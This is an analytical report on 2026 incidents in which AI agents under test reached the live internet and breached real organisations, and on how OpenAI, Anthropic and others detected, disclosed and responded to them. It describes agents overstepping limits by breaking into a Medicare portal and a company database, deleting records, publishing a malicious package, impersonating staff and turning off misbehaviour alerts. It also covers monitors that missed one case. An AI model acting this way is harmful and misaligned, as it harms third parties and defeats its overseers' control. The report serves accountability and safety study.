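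Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had warnings but missed some and failed to act on others. In late May an internal team noticed agents on the message board, and agents with internet access they shouldn't have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to one of the security tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

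Given what OpenAI could have found out at the time, its original set-up was defensible, but restarting the tests without the monitors was reckless. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response didn't understand what the message board meant. But one of its teams had seen the board in May, and poor communication between teams doesn't excuse an organisation with thousands of staff.

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training of new models. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at or above a set capability level uses tools in this kind of training or testing. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

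There is already some reason to doubt how well this works. In a lawsuit filed in November, the state of California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. No court has tested the claim. If it is true and the alert counted as severe, the staff didn't follow the 30-minute rule.

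### The Medicare portal

In an earlier incident, in June, an internal OpenAI agent was doing a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or anyone's personal information.

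OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a government address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

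An agent that researches health spending needs the web, so the access wasn't excessive. But no check stopped the agent, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record what had happened, and the risk fell on a foreign government that hadn't agreed to it. This was probably reckless too, though less clearly so than the July restart, because a company could reasonably have expected the agent to stick to research. The late May sightings, about three weeks earlier, weaken that defence.

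OpenAI's conduct has since improved. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. This had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a further hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

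### Anthropic's unsealed tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking used in its released models, though the models kept their safety training.

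The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later, fuller assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model compromised a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

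The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic was reckless in an ordinary way. It had agents whose job was to break into computers, and it connected them to the whole internet without knowing it. Nobody had confirmed the statement in the instructions that the machines were offline. An OpenClaw user who never opens the settings page makes much the same mistake. OpenAI had a real barrier but did too little when it began to fail. Anthropic had no barrier, and it had no warnings because it mostly reviewed only samples of such tests after they had finished. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months.

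Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that make up its models, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

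AI developers gave the weakest protection to strangers on the internet, who were the ones harmed. A hobbyist who backs up their own files and forgets about other people's makes a similar choice. The comparison is a little unfair, because protecting customer data also protects other people, and a stolen model could harm many.

Anthropic paused its outside security tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It built a system that blocks an agent's action if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and that the task can be solved. They must also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no connection.

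When Anthropic ran its monitors over the old records, it found that the ones reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of check.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It has since partly withdrawn that and now lists "recklessness" among the causes, meaning the models' willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. This report instead uses the word for how a person or organisation delegates to agents. A model's bad behaviour doesn't excuse the company that connected it, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

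### Meta, Google and outside testers

Meta in August and Google in September made similar disclosures about tests run with an outside contractor. In an article on a small news site, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts Meta's case among five in which agents from three developers reached real organisations' systems. How reckless these tests were depends on whether other safeguards backed up the contractor's isolation. If none did, the verdict on Anthropic applies to Meta and Google too.

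The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models, and Cross cites an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Anthropic says that in an incident AISI reported on 4 August, testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Deliberate access is easier to defend than an open connection nobody knows about, provided someone is watching and can stop the run.

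Incidents continued after these disclosures. In October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff during an evaluation, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents accessed no private data.

The concern about large firms acting through small ones also applies to outside testers, because a contractor may have much less to lose than the developer whose model it runs. Nothing suggests that developers chose contractors for that reason, and Anthropic says it uses them because they offer more varied tests and an independent view. It also said it would fix the problems as if it alone were responsible.

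### Were these ordinary delegations?

A defender of the developers could object that most of these incidents happened in tests, some with safeguards lowered on purpose. Developers have a good reason to lower them, because they need to know what a model can do before they release it, and they learn little about its ability to attack if it refuses to try. A small business that uses an agent to take bookings does not ask it to break into a server. When OpenAI reran its security test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will go wrong.

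These cases are better evidence of how careful the companies were. A developer that removes one check for a good reason can add others, and Anthropic wrote that running models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is contained. In these cases the companies removed safeguards and also monitored the models less closely than they monitored their employees' coding agents. They couldn't rely on the models to avoid harmful actions either. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

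The objection also doesn't cover every case. The Medicare agent was assigned research, and nobody had told it to attack anything. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts meant to flag misbehaviour, though no outside party was affected, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

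### Who looks for failures, and who reports them

The other objection is that developers find more failures because they keep logs and search them. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server does no such review. If their agent did ten tasks a day and failed at Anthropic's rate, they would expect such a failure about once every six years, and might never notice it.

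This objection is largely right. Public incidents can't show that developers are more reckless than hobbyists, because nobody has searched the hobbyists' logs. But the objection doesn't change how any single incident should be judged, and it slightly overstates how open the developers have been.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
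| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached by 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Date not stated |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed it publicly, but told the affected organisations within three days of finding out.

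The number of known incidents kept rising through the autumn. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six more on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting them. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, generally without naming them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. The figure then passed 100, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) refers to at least 80 cyber incidents and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 public. The 80 are occasions when OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, not necessarily successful attacks.

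Outside scrutiny has also been limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the warning signs, Fortune reported. The investigators spent six days on site, according to the opening of their report as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say that, except where noted, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even a developer's own logs can be misleading. In the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, The Decoder reported. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

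### What the money bought

Resources clearly helped after things went wrong. A freelancer whose agent had broken into a government website couldn't have reviewed 50 petabytes of records or scanned 481 million transcripts, and probably would never have found out about the break-in. Both companies also had to delay research. Pressure to move quickly can make a well-funded company careless, but in April, well before the incidents became public, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them.

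Resources helped much less before the incidents. Both companies had protected their products fairly well but their tests badly. The missing precautions were inexpensive: a student can check whether a computer is connected to the internet, and OpenAI already had the monitors it didn't switch on. These cases come from a handful of companies, so they can't show that wealth makes anyone careless. They do show that a principal's money and expertise shouldn't be treated as evidence that its agents are properly restrained.

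They also weaken the first step of the argument about hobbyists, that an agent can reach only what its principal can give it. OpenAI had no access to Hugging Face's servers to give its agents, but they got in anyway. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Anyone could then run such a model at home with its safeguards removed, and it could damage systems that its owner can't access.
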